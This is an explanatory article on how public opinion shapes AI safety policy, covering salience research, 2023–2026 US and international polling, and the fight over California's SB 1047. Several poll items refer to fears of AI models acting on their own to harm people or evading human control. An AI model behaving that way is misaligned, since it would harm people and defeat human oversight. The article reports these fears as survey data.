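# Public opinion and AI safety policy: how risk warnings are received and what rules become possible

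## What does it mean for public opinion to constrain AI safety policy?

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety policy deals with severe harm from the most capable AI systems. Its main instruments are safety rules, which are binding requirements on developers to test their systems, report on them or limit what they build. Some supporters want these rules because of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Others care more about present-day harms such as job loss, fraud or danger to children, and many people worry about both.

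In a democracy, legislators vote on safety rules and depend on the public for re-election, so the public has some influence over AI policy, though less than polls may suggest. A large majority can favour a rule for years without getting it, and a rule that few people have heard of can pass easily. Political scientists developed most of the concepts that explain this by studying older issues, such as guns, defence budgets and company takeovers, mostly in the United States.

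### Direction, strength and salience

The direction of an opinion is the side a person takes. Its strength is how much the person cares about the outcome, for instance whether they care enough to write to a legislator or give money. Salience is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Strength and salience often go together, but someone may detest a policy and still choose a candidate based on inflation. Pollsters measure direction by asking whether people favour a proposal, and they usually measure salience by asking people to name or rank the country's problems. In the September 2026 round of Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a monthly American series, 30% named the government or poor leadership and 13% the cost of living.

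Background checks on gun buyers are the standard American example of a popular policy that changes few votes. In Stanford's *Background Checks and Waiting Periods*, a review of national surveys from 2022 and 2023, support for checks on all buyers ranged from 74% to 92% depending on the question. Support was about 90% after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, but four months later a Senate measure to expand the checks fell short of the 60 votes it needed. Few Americans treat guns as a leading problem. In 2017 Gallup surveys cited in *The Tyranny of the Single Minded* (Bouton, Conconi and colleagues, 2019), fewer than 2% of respondents named gun control as the country's most important problem.

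The public took the Senate defeat calmly. In Pew Research Center's *Mixed Reactions to Senate Gun Vote* (2013), a survey from the days after the vote, 15% of Americans were angry and 32% disappointed, while 20% were very happy and 19% relieved. Pew asked about a wider package of gun legislation, so these figures are not exactly comparable with the 90%. Still, many supporters of background checks cannot have minded the defeat much.

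A senator may side with the 10% who oppose background checks because each voter has only one vote with which to judge a politician on every issue. Most supporters of background checks vote on other issues, so a senator who disappoints them loses little support, whereas committed gun-rights voters vote on guns. Bouton, Conconi and colleagues (2013), in *The U.S. Senate's failure to pass gun control legislation is the victory*, tested this reasoning on Senate gun votes from 1993 to 2010. Senators serve six-year terms and a third of them face election every two years, so every vote includes some senators who are close to an election and others who are not. Democratic senators became 15.3 to 18.9 percent more likely to vote the pro-gun way in the last two years of their terms. Senators who were retiring or held very safe seats did not shift.

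The pattern extends beyond guns and can also favour the left. In the later paper, Bouton and colleagues found that Republican senators moved towards environmental protection as elections approached, because most people who vote on that issue alone support it. Elections made no difference on abortion, where both sides have single-issue voters. Campaign money also mattered on guns, but it could not explain why senators shifted when they did. For AI, this research suggests considering whether anyone on either side will base their vote on the issue, not just how large the majority for safety rules is.

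### How opinion reaches policy

In the simplest account, public opinion constrains policy through elections. If two parties compete for a majority, each has reason to move towards the voter in the middle, and policy ends up near what that voter wants. The political scientists Torben Iversen and David Soskice defend a version of this view, in which decisive voters set economic policy and business lobbies are weak. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue nearly the reverse, that concentrated wealth captures regulation and keeps it. Culpepper (2021) takes a position between them in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, arguing that voters can discipline politicians, but only on a few issues at a time because their attention is limited.

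A second body of work concerns what happens to opinion after a government acts. Surveys often ask people whether they want more or less of something than they have now. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, wrote the answer as a difference:

R = P* − P

Here P* is the level of policy the public prefers, P is the current level, and R is the public's demand for more. If the government supplies more, P rises and R falls, even though P* has not changed. A thermostat works the same way, running the heat until the room is warm enough.

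Wlezien tested the idea on US federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured demand as the share of people who thought the government spent too little, minus the share who thought it spent too much. The public's preferred level of spending can't be observed directly, so for defence he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. Other things equal, each 1% rise in defence appropriations cut net support for more spending by 2.7 points. This estimate rests on only fifteen yearly observations, but it barely changed when he left out the two years with the largest increases. For social programmes, the same rise cut net support by only 0.18 points, and people responded mainly to the social budget as a whole. Wlezien attributed this to less news about individual programmes reaching the public.

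Stuart Soroka, who developed the thermostat model further with Wlezien, holds that it works only where citizens get enough clear and accurate information about policy change, and that the division of power between central and regional governments affects how clear that information is (Soroka 2017). In the Niskanen Center interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), the two reported that newspapers and television do give a good indication of which way national policy is heading.

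When a poll asks whether the government should do more about AI, the answers measure R. In a country with few safety rules, a high share saying yes may reflect how few rules there are, and it cannot show how strict a regime people would accept. That share may fall after a law passes even if no one has stopped worrying.

The thermostat may not work for AI at all. A testing requirement has no yearly budget line for the news to report, which makes it more like a social programme than defence. Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, also limit the thermostatic pattern to partisan issues, and AI may not be one yet. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that political ideology did not predict whether respondents wanted AI regulated.

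Both accounts assume that voters are paying attention. Pepper Culpepper's theory of "quiet politics" covers the many issues on which they are not. He studied the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which matter a great deal to managers but very little to voters. Culpepper (2010), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". While voters pay little attention to an issue, politicians leave it to people with expertise, often in committees whose members come from the firms concerned. Journalists rely on the same people for explanations. Once voters start to care, politicians lose votes by siding with the firms.

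Research on lobbying in the United States fits the idea that public opinion constrains policy. Mark A. Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, took a position. According to American Affairs, the Chamber tended to lose unless the public was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often the ones voters notice.

The theory has limits. Business can also win on issues that get public attention, and firms are not the only groups that benefit from a lack of it. Culpepper points to work on Danish trade unions that use the same methods. An issue's salience is also not fixed. In *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, which introduces a collection of studies on the theory, Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen stress that people construct salience. Campaigners, companies and journalists all influence whether the public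 pays attention.

Culpepper sees AI as an example of this. In a June 2026 interview, *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026), he described a wide split between a public that wants guardrails and an elite that wants to "let it rip". Some campaigners for safety rules base their strategy on the same theory. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment, and argued that American policy would favour the industry by default without mass mobilisation. They are advocates arguing for public campaigns, though Culpepper shares their premise.

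### Blocking, permitting and forcing a rule

Regulatory feasibility is whether a government can pass a rule, enforce it and keep it, given the people and institutions able to block it. Legitimacy is public acceptance that a rule, and the body imposing it, has a right to be obeyed. A rule can have one without much of the other. According to Culpepper, Amazon wrote the privacy law that Virginia adopted, and a legislator pasted the text into a bill. Such a law is plainly feasible, but it is unclear how many Virginians would think it legitimate if they knew its origin.

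Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with regulation that matches their preferences, and that these preferences also shape which options elected officials can credibly pursue. The claim about compliance comes from earlier research, and their own survey did not test it.

Public opinion can block a rule outright. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax in a popular initiative, business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated this, and opinion turned against the tax. A determined minority can also block a rule, as the Senate's gun vote shows.

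More often, public opinion permits a rule. Most people approve, or at least would not object, and officials and organised interests decide. Stanford concludes from the survey figures that politicians risk little by backing background checks, but the Democratic senators who changed their votes before elections evidently judged the risk differently. The review looks at which way the public as a whole leans, while the senators had to think about the voters who would remember how they voted. Majority support for AI safety rules could easily be permission of this kind.

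It takes more for public opinion to force a rule. In *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee discuss the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform of 2010. Republican senators were holding up the bill when a Senate committee released internal Goldman Sachs emails in which staff disparaged an investment the bank was selling to its own clients. The senators' resistance collapsed within days. Culpepper says the Republicans still disliked the bill but did not want to defend Goldman Sachs on television. Public opinion on financial regulation had to become salient when a bill was ready, but it did not have to change direction.

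Outrage does not always create a common demand for new rules. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Republicans and Democrats agreed that its founder had committed fraud. But left-leaning media blamed weak regulation while right-leaning media blamed the founder's character, and no such demand emerged.

Even a rule won through public pressure may not last. Congress loosened Dodd-Frank in 2018, after public attention had moved on, and Silicon Valley Bank, one of the banks freed from some requirements, failed in 2023. In California, the property developer Alastair Mactaggart pushed the legislature into passing a privacy law in 2018 by proposing a ballot measure. When technology companies tried to weaken the law, he put a second measure to the voters in 2020, which allowed later amendments to strengthen the law but not weaken it. The measure passed with about 56% of the vote.

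### What polls and survey experiments can show

A poll can show what share of a population gives a certain answer to a question at one time. In a survey experiment, researchers show different texts to randomly chosen groups and can measure how much the difference in the texts changes the answers.

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also ran an experiment in which respondents chose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, such as whether the aim was safety or innovation. Proposals aimed at safety had a 12-point higher chance of being chosen. Because the features varied at random, the researchers can attribute that gap to the stated aim rather than to other features of the proposals. But respondents chose only between AI policies and didn't have to give up anything on health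 care or taxes to get either one. The result is therefore evidence about direction (which AI policies people prefer), but provides little evidence about salience (how much AI policy matters to them compared with other issues).

### Public warnings from 2023 to 2025

A public warning about AI can work on opinion in more than one way. It may persuade people that the danger is real, or it may raise the salience of a danger they already believed in. Four warnings come up repeatedly in the debate:

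- March 2023: the pause letter. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety statement. In a single sentence, prominent researchers and company heads called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no particular policy. Trippenbach and colleagues judged it the most successful of such efforts at winning public and media attention.
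- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this book Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with present methods. They called for an international halt.
- October 2025: the superintelligence statement. The Future of Life Institute gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it.

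Over those two and a half years, the demands went from a six-month pause to a ban without an end date. The October 2025 statement also made public consent a condition for lifting the ban. Further warnings followed in September 2026.

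## What do people think about AI risk and regulation?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, worry that it could threaten humanity, and want binding rules for the companies that build it. How strict they want those rules to be is less clear, because their answers depend heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. People in other countries also support regulation, though they agree less about its purpose.

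### American opinion in September 2026

Quinnipiac University polled Americans soon after the September warnings and released the results on 30 September as *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents (programs that act without a person directing each step). Since 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents must have been concerned about AI threatening human survival but more worried about humans using AI to do harm than about autonomous agents.

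Support for rules was higher still. Ninety-one percent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. Another question found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% opposed such standards. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 81% of the 1,202 adults Quinnipiac interviewed put safety before innovation, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

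Most respondents did not regard slower AI development as a drawback. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do about pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or had no opinion. People who already want AI to slow down give up nothing by accepting standards that slow it down, so even with the phrase about slowing development, the 86% figure is weak evidence of what people would sacrifice for safety.

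CBS News had found the same preference for slowing AI development over stopping it in a poll published on 18 September. Its *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They also worried about jobs, but were optimistic about AI's contribution to science.

In a third poll, AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, while about a quarter thought the pace was right. AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important,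 and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half gave that rating to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could rate every aim as very important, so these figures don't show which aim they would choose if two conflicted.

Other pollsters got similar results on pace. In an Economist/YouGov poll covered in TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*, 71% thought development was too fast. In a Fox News poll that asked about the use of AI rather than its development, about 6 in 10 registered voters thought the pace was too fast.

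Americans already held these views before the September warnings. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adult citizens from February and March 2026, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. Even among the small group who expected AI's effect on the country to be very positive, 43% said too little. Respondents were judging the policy of the time, when there was very little federal regulation.

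### Comparison with 2023

The research organisation Rethink Priorities ran two online polls in 2023, one before and one after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI. In June, it showed 2,407 American adults the statement and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with it and 26% disagreed. In April, it had asked 2,444 adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% picked AI, the least popular choice, while 42% picked nuclear war. The next least popular choice, a pandemic, got 8%.

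These results are compatible, because a person can want AI risk to be a global priority and still think another disaster is more likely. Many respondents evidently thought extinction from AI was unlikely. When Rethink Priorities asked in June for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. A few very high answers can pull up a mean, so 26% is a poor estimate of the typical respondent's view.

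Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* followed up on the dissenters. Of these, 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, although some of them accepted that it posed other risks. Others argued that AI was not yet a threat and that more imminent dangers should come first. Only 8.8% said AI would remain under human control.

Fear of AI appears to have grown since then. In a YouGov poll from early 2023, 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, in the Cobb County Courier, describes a national poll from April 2025 in which 56% worried AI would threaten the future of humanity. Quinnipiac's 73% is higher again. But the three polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially" threaten survival, which is easier to agree with than a prediction.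 Some of the apparent rise must come from wording, and these polls can't show how much.

The preference for caution has changed less. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a compilation by an American campaign group, includes a YouGov poll from August 2023, when far fewer Americans had used AI, in which 72% of voters preferred to slow its development. It also includes an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that development needed to slow down.

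### How the options move the answers

The clearest evidence on answer options comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. The institute offered respondents two of three approaches at a time and varied the pairing. The first was mandatory safety and security standards, including guardrails against AI that helps people make bioweapons or evades human control. The second was no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did with AI. The third was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe.

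The table compares support for this ban with answers to similar proposals in other polls.

| Poll | Proposal | Alternative | Support for the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe | No regulation | 63% (17% for no regulation) |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban until proven safe | Mandatory standards | 21% (66% for standards) |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | Three other options on pace | 30% (47% for slowing down) |
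| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on some AI research | Oppose, neutral or don't know | 51% (25% opposed) |

Support for the same ban fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%, so the majority consistently ranked standards first, the ban second and no regulation last. A voter with that ranking would choose the ban in the first question and reject it in the second without changing their mind. Still, advocates and opponents of a ban could each accurately quote a figure that supports their side.

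The institute found the same pattern for local data centres. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% preferred no data centre. When the data centre came with guardrails, including job protections, that share fell to 38%, and 47% accepted the regulated version.

Support for a proposal tends to be highest when pollsters ask about it on its own. When the institute asked respondents whether they agreed with several statements, some 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, although the question did not specify how one would work. And 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This second proposal is close to the ban that only 21% preferred to standards. People tend to agree with statements in polls (known as acquiescence), and a question about a single proposal gives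 them no milder policy to choose instead.

Leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a Fox News poll that gave registered voters two choices. About 8 in 10 favoured careful development and 2 in 10 favoured rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. People who liked the current pace had no way to say so. When Fox News asked in April 2026 which party would handle AI better, 51% of voters said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, leaving the Democrats with 23% and the Republicans with 21%. Without that option, the Fox News results make it look as if nearly every voter trusted one of the parties on AI.

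Polls can get different results even with nearly identical wording. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Three months later Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and estimated 70% in favour and 21% against. The gap was wider on whether AI would do more good than harm, with 9% expecting more good in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth had described AI as computers that can think for themselves, which may have made people think of hostile machines. Rethink Priorities had also offered more answer options, and it could not establish what caused the difference. These gaps are larger than most of the changes that commentators try to explain, so it is much safer to infer a trend from one pollster repeating the same question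 than from different pollsters' questions.

### Differences by party and age

Democrats generally favour regulation more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends on the question. In AP-NORC's poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. Annenberg found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The AI Policy Institute found much smaller gaps on specific measures. When the alternative was no regulation, 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans supported mandatory standards, and 72% of each party supported pre-release safety tests. More Republicans than Democrats supported export controls (72% to 61%).

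One likely reason is that asking whether the government has done enough, unlike asking about safety tests, prompts people to judge the government in power, which was Republican in early 2026. The samples also differ. The AI Policy Institute recruited likely voters from online panels that anyone can join, while AP-NORC draws its panel at random from the population.

Annenberg also tested partisanship by asking whether Kamala Harris, who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done a better job than President Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight. In each party, 22% thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Many Americans do not yet connect AI policy with either party, so they have no party position to follow when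 pollsters ask about it.

Polls disagree on how concern about AI varies with age. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 41% of those under 35. Fox News also found that older voters were more likely to say AI use was moving too fast. But AP-NORC found that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. Women were more worried than men in several of these polls. In the AI Policy Institute's, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited.

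### An experiment in seven countries

It is hard to tell from an ordinary poll what people are reacting to. Someone who supports "government safety standards" may care about safety, or may just trust the government more than companies. Lundgren and Tallberg separated these motives with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. They surveyed people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

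The proposals varied in three features, each with two versions, which made eight possible combinations. The aim was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI. The rules came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied at either the national or the international level. Respondents saw two proposals at a time, chose one, and then rated both on a scale from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks.

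Because the versions varied at random, the researchers could take all the proposals aimed at safety, calculate the share that respondents chose, and compare it with the same figure for innovation. Statisticians call this share a marginal mean:

M(safety) = number of safety proposals chosen ÷ number of safety proposals shown

Respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, so the average proposal was chosen 50% of the time. The 12-point gap between safety and innovation therefore means that respondents chose safety proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation proposals roughly 44%. But in about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. In the remaining pairs, the gap implies that people chose safety over innovation about 60% of the time.

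This is well below the 81% of Americans who put safety before innovation in Quinnipiac's poll, partly because the experiment covers seven countries, some with much weaker preferences than the United States. Respondents were also weighing two other features, and some were not reading closely (39% failed a demanding attention check). And the innovation proposals were a kind of regulation too, which respondents on average rated above the midpoint of the scale. The experiment measures the relative weight of features better than it measures how many people want safety first. Safety mattered most, and the preference for it over innovation was about four times as large as the preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules.

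The table shows results by country, in order of average agreement that AI requires regulation.

| Country | AI requires regulation (1–7) | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred rule-maker | Preferred level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
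| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Agreement that AI requires regulation is highest in China, but the preference for safety there is among the weakest. This may be partly because Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to habits in using rating scales. Forced choices avoid that problem. Chinese respondents leaned towards safety in these, but the p-value was 0.072. If they had no preference, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

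The Chinese result is weak evidence of a small preference for safety and does not prove that Chinese people are indifferent. In a supplementary analysis, the Indian preference also fell just short of the 5% significance threshold. Both preferences passed it when the researchers removed the weights that correct for under-represented groups. In India, a few people with little education counted up to 17 times as much as an average respondent, which makes the weighted estimate less precise. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may value technology-driven growth more, but did not test this.

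They also compared elites, defined as people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. Elites had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did, and a stronger preference for governments over firms. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. If the result holds up, legislators and senior officials who judge by the people around them will tend to underestimate how much the public cares about safety, because they mostly come from this group. Agreement that AI requires regulation rose with both education and income across the whole sample, so elites are not against regulation as such.

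The preference for safety was strongest among people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly. Left-right ideology made no difference. In Germany, however, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political orientation and on whether people thought the European Union's planned AI law was adequate. The study used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people and measured politics by which party they intended to vote for, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used views on inequality, public ownership and the role of government. Party loyalty may shape opinion on AI even where those broader beliefs do not.

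Polling in Britain suggests that the public worries much less about AI risk than about nuclear weapons or climate change, though AI risk is not an entirely niche concern, according to Rethink Priorities. Americans ranked these risks similarly in 2023.

### How stable are these views?

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 72% of American adults worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. It warned that because the subject was so new to most people, some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", formed only because someone asked. Its results show how much the form of a question could matter. In April, when respondents chose from a list of verbal options, about 66% said extinction from AI was "not at all likely". In June, when the survey asked for a percentage, Rethink Priorities estimated that only 13% would answer zero. The June question covered a longer period, up to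 2100, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Americans are more familiar with AI than they used to be. In Annenberg's survey from early 2026, 78% had heard at least a moderate amount about it. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Fewer people now encounter AI for the first time in a survey, though being familiar with a chatbot does not give someone a considered view on licensing or safety tests.

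Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment allows a more direct check because it showed the proposals in random order. Respondents chose the first proposal 55.8% of the time, so position influenced them about as much as whether a proposal aimed at safety. Such effects are common in these experiments and do not distort the averages, since safety proposals came first as often as innovation ones. But they suggest that many respondents had no firm view on the particular pair they were shown.

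The preference for safety was about the same whether a set of questions came first, second or third. The preference for government over firms grew by three or four points in the later sets, which is about as large as the average preference. Support for international rules also rose in the third set. People seem to have already had a view about safety, but to have formed some of their views on institutions while answering. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among those who passed the attention check, so careless answers did not create it.

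Poll totals can stay the same while many individuals change their answers in opposite directions. Fox News found that 63% of voters doubted the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely moved since 2023, but individual voters' views may have been less stable. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to shift as people experience AI's effects, and compare it with opinion on nuclear energy, which has been very sensitive to accidents and other prominent events.

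New laws may affect public opinion less than accidents do, because fewer people notice them. In the German survey, whether someone had heard of the European Union's AI law depended mainly on whether they sought out information about AI. People who want safety rules may therefore not know when their government passes them.

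## Why has majority support for AI regulation led to so little US federal law?

By autumn 2026 Congress had passed no law setting safety rules for the most capable AI systems, although large majorities of Americans wanted such rules. The closest it had come was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. California and New York did pass safety rules, but weaker ones than their sponsors first proposed.

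The gap between public opinion and federal law has four common explanations. Voters may care too little about AI to punish inaction. Companies may have blocked laws through lobbying and campaign money. The parties may be too divided. The people who want regulation may also disagree about which rules they want.

The state laws help separate these explanations. The same companies lobbied in California and New York, and there is no sign that voters there cared much more about AI than other Americans did. But Democrats controlled both state governments, whereas most bills need 60 votes in the US Senate. Congress was also divided over whether a federal law should override state laws, a dispute that no state has. That dispute and the low priority voters give AI explain most of why Congress has passed so little. Lobbying seems to have mattered most where a single governor could stop a bill.

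### How voters ranked AI in 2026

AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance in January 2026, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*. The firm, which tests campaign messages for Democrats, surveyed 8,559 people and found that AI had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. It already outranked guns, climate change and abortion, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*.

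Few voters rank AI among the country's biggest issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,012 likely voters to pick the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while 46% picked the cost of living first or second. When the firm repeated the question a month later, in Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), AI was the first choice of 2% and the second choice of 2%. The total was still 4%, and the change in first choices was within the margin of error, which was above 3.5 points.

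The Echelon surveys can't be combined with Blue Rose's to show a trend. AI tied for tenth of 16 issues in Echelon's July survey and ranked 29th of 39 in Blue Rose's, but Echelon used a shorter list and a different question. Climate change ranked above AI in both Echelon surveys and below it in Blue Rose's. Below the top few issues, the order depends a lot on the method. AI's salience was low through July 2026 on either measure, and it rose after the warnings that September.

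Many more people were concerned about AI than made it a priority. In July, 49% of adults told Pew Research Center that they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 56% for petrol prices and 44% for people being unable to find work (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). Pew's respondents could say they were very concerned about all three, whereas Echelon made its respondents choose.

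Voters can also care about AI without paying attention to safety rules. Blue Rose found that 79% of respondents worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. It argued that voters care about rising costs and an economy they believe is rigged, and that debates about regulation and policy specifics miss these concerns. If that is right, a politician could respond to growing concern about AI by helping displaced workers, without adding rules on testing powerful models.

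A small group of committed voters can still be influential, as on guns. Only 1% of voters in each Echelon survey named gun rights as the biggest issue, and about as many named AI. No one has shown that the voters who named AI choose candidates based on AI policy, or that most of them want the same policy.

Both parties also lack an obvious electoral reason to act. Majorities of Republican and Democratic voters support mandatory standards, so the party division that matters is among politicians. But in Pew's survey, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. A party that passed a safety law would have no established reputation on AI to defend and, before September, would have had few votes to win.

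### SB 1047 and its rival polls

California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, would have made developers of very large AI models test them for catastrophic risks and adopt safeguards. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, wrote that with no federal law in place, the bill would have set a de facto national standard.

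Both sides of the debate over California's SB 1047 used polls to claim public support. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024), commissioned by the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a co-sponsor of the bill, found 77% in favour. Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) found only 28% in favour, and the California Chamber of Commerce publicised it just before the final votes. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, and Dean Ball, a researcher sceptical of it, wrote the questions for a third poll together. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

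| Poll | How it described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | Companies must test for "catastrophic harm to society" and add "reasonable safeguards" | 77% | Not reported |
| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | A new state agency, with fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI and Ball, September 2024 | "implementing safety protocols, conducting audits, and certifying compliance", followed by arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |

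The supporters' question gave examples of catastrophe, such as AI shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, but it included no argument against the bill and did not mention the state board the bill would have created. The Chamber's question did not mention safety tests or catastrophic harm, so respondents read about fines and "state bureaucrats" without learning what the bill was for. In the previous question, they had read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs.

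The Chamber's description was also misleading about who would pay. A small start-up does not spend $100 million training a model, and The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine that obtained the full poll, wrote that this threshold exceeded the estimated cost of any known model at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) lists several provisions that opponents had misdescribed, including which developers the bill covered. Even with the Chamber's wording, the poll did not find majority opposition to the bill.

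The joint poll is the best guide to what Californians thought. It mentioned the state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, and it included the opponents' argument that the bill would concentrate power in the industry by harming open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). It found 62% in favour, close to the 59% in AIPI's own July poll and the 65% in its August *Poll*, which found 25% opposed. The criticism that the wording of AIPI's earlier polls had produced the majority therefore looks wrong.

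But support was soft. When the joint poll named prominent people and organisations on each side, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. When AIPI (2024) asked in July what Governor Gavin Newsom should do if the bill passed, 52% said he should sign it, 14% said he should veto it and 34% were not sure. The undecided third had just read AIPI's summary of the bill and the arguments, while many voters outside the survey probably knew nothing about it.

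The legislature passed the bill easily. An early version got through the state Senate by 32 votes to 1, and the first count in the Assembly was 41 to 9. Public opinion may have helped. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, an Assembly member who was promoting AI bills that year, told KQED that protection from AI risks was "polling at astronomical rates". But legislators like to cite polls that support their positions, and her remark does not show that any vote depended on polling.

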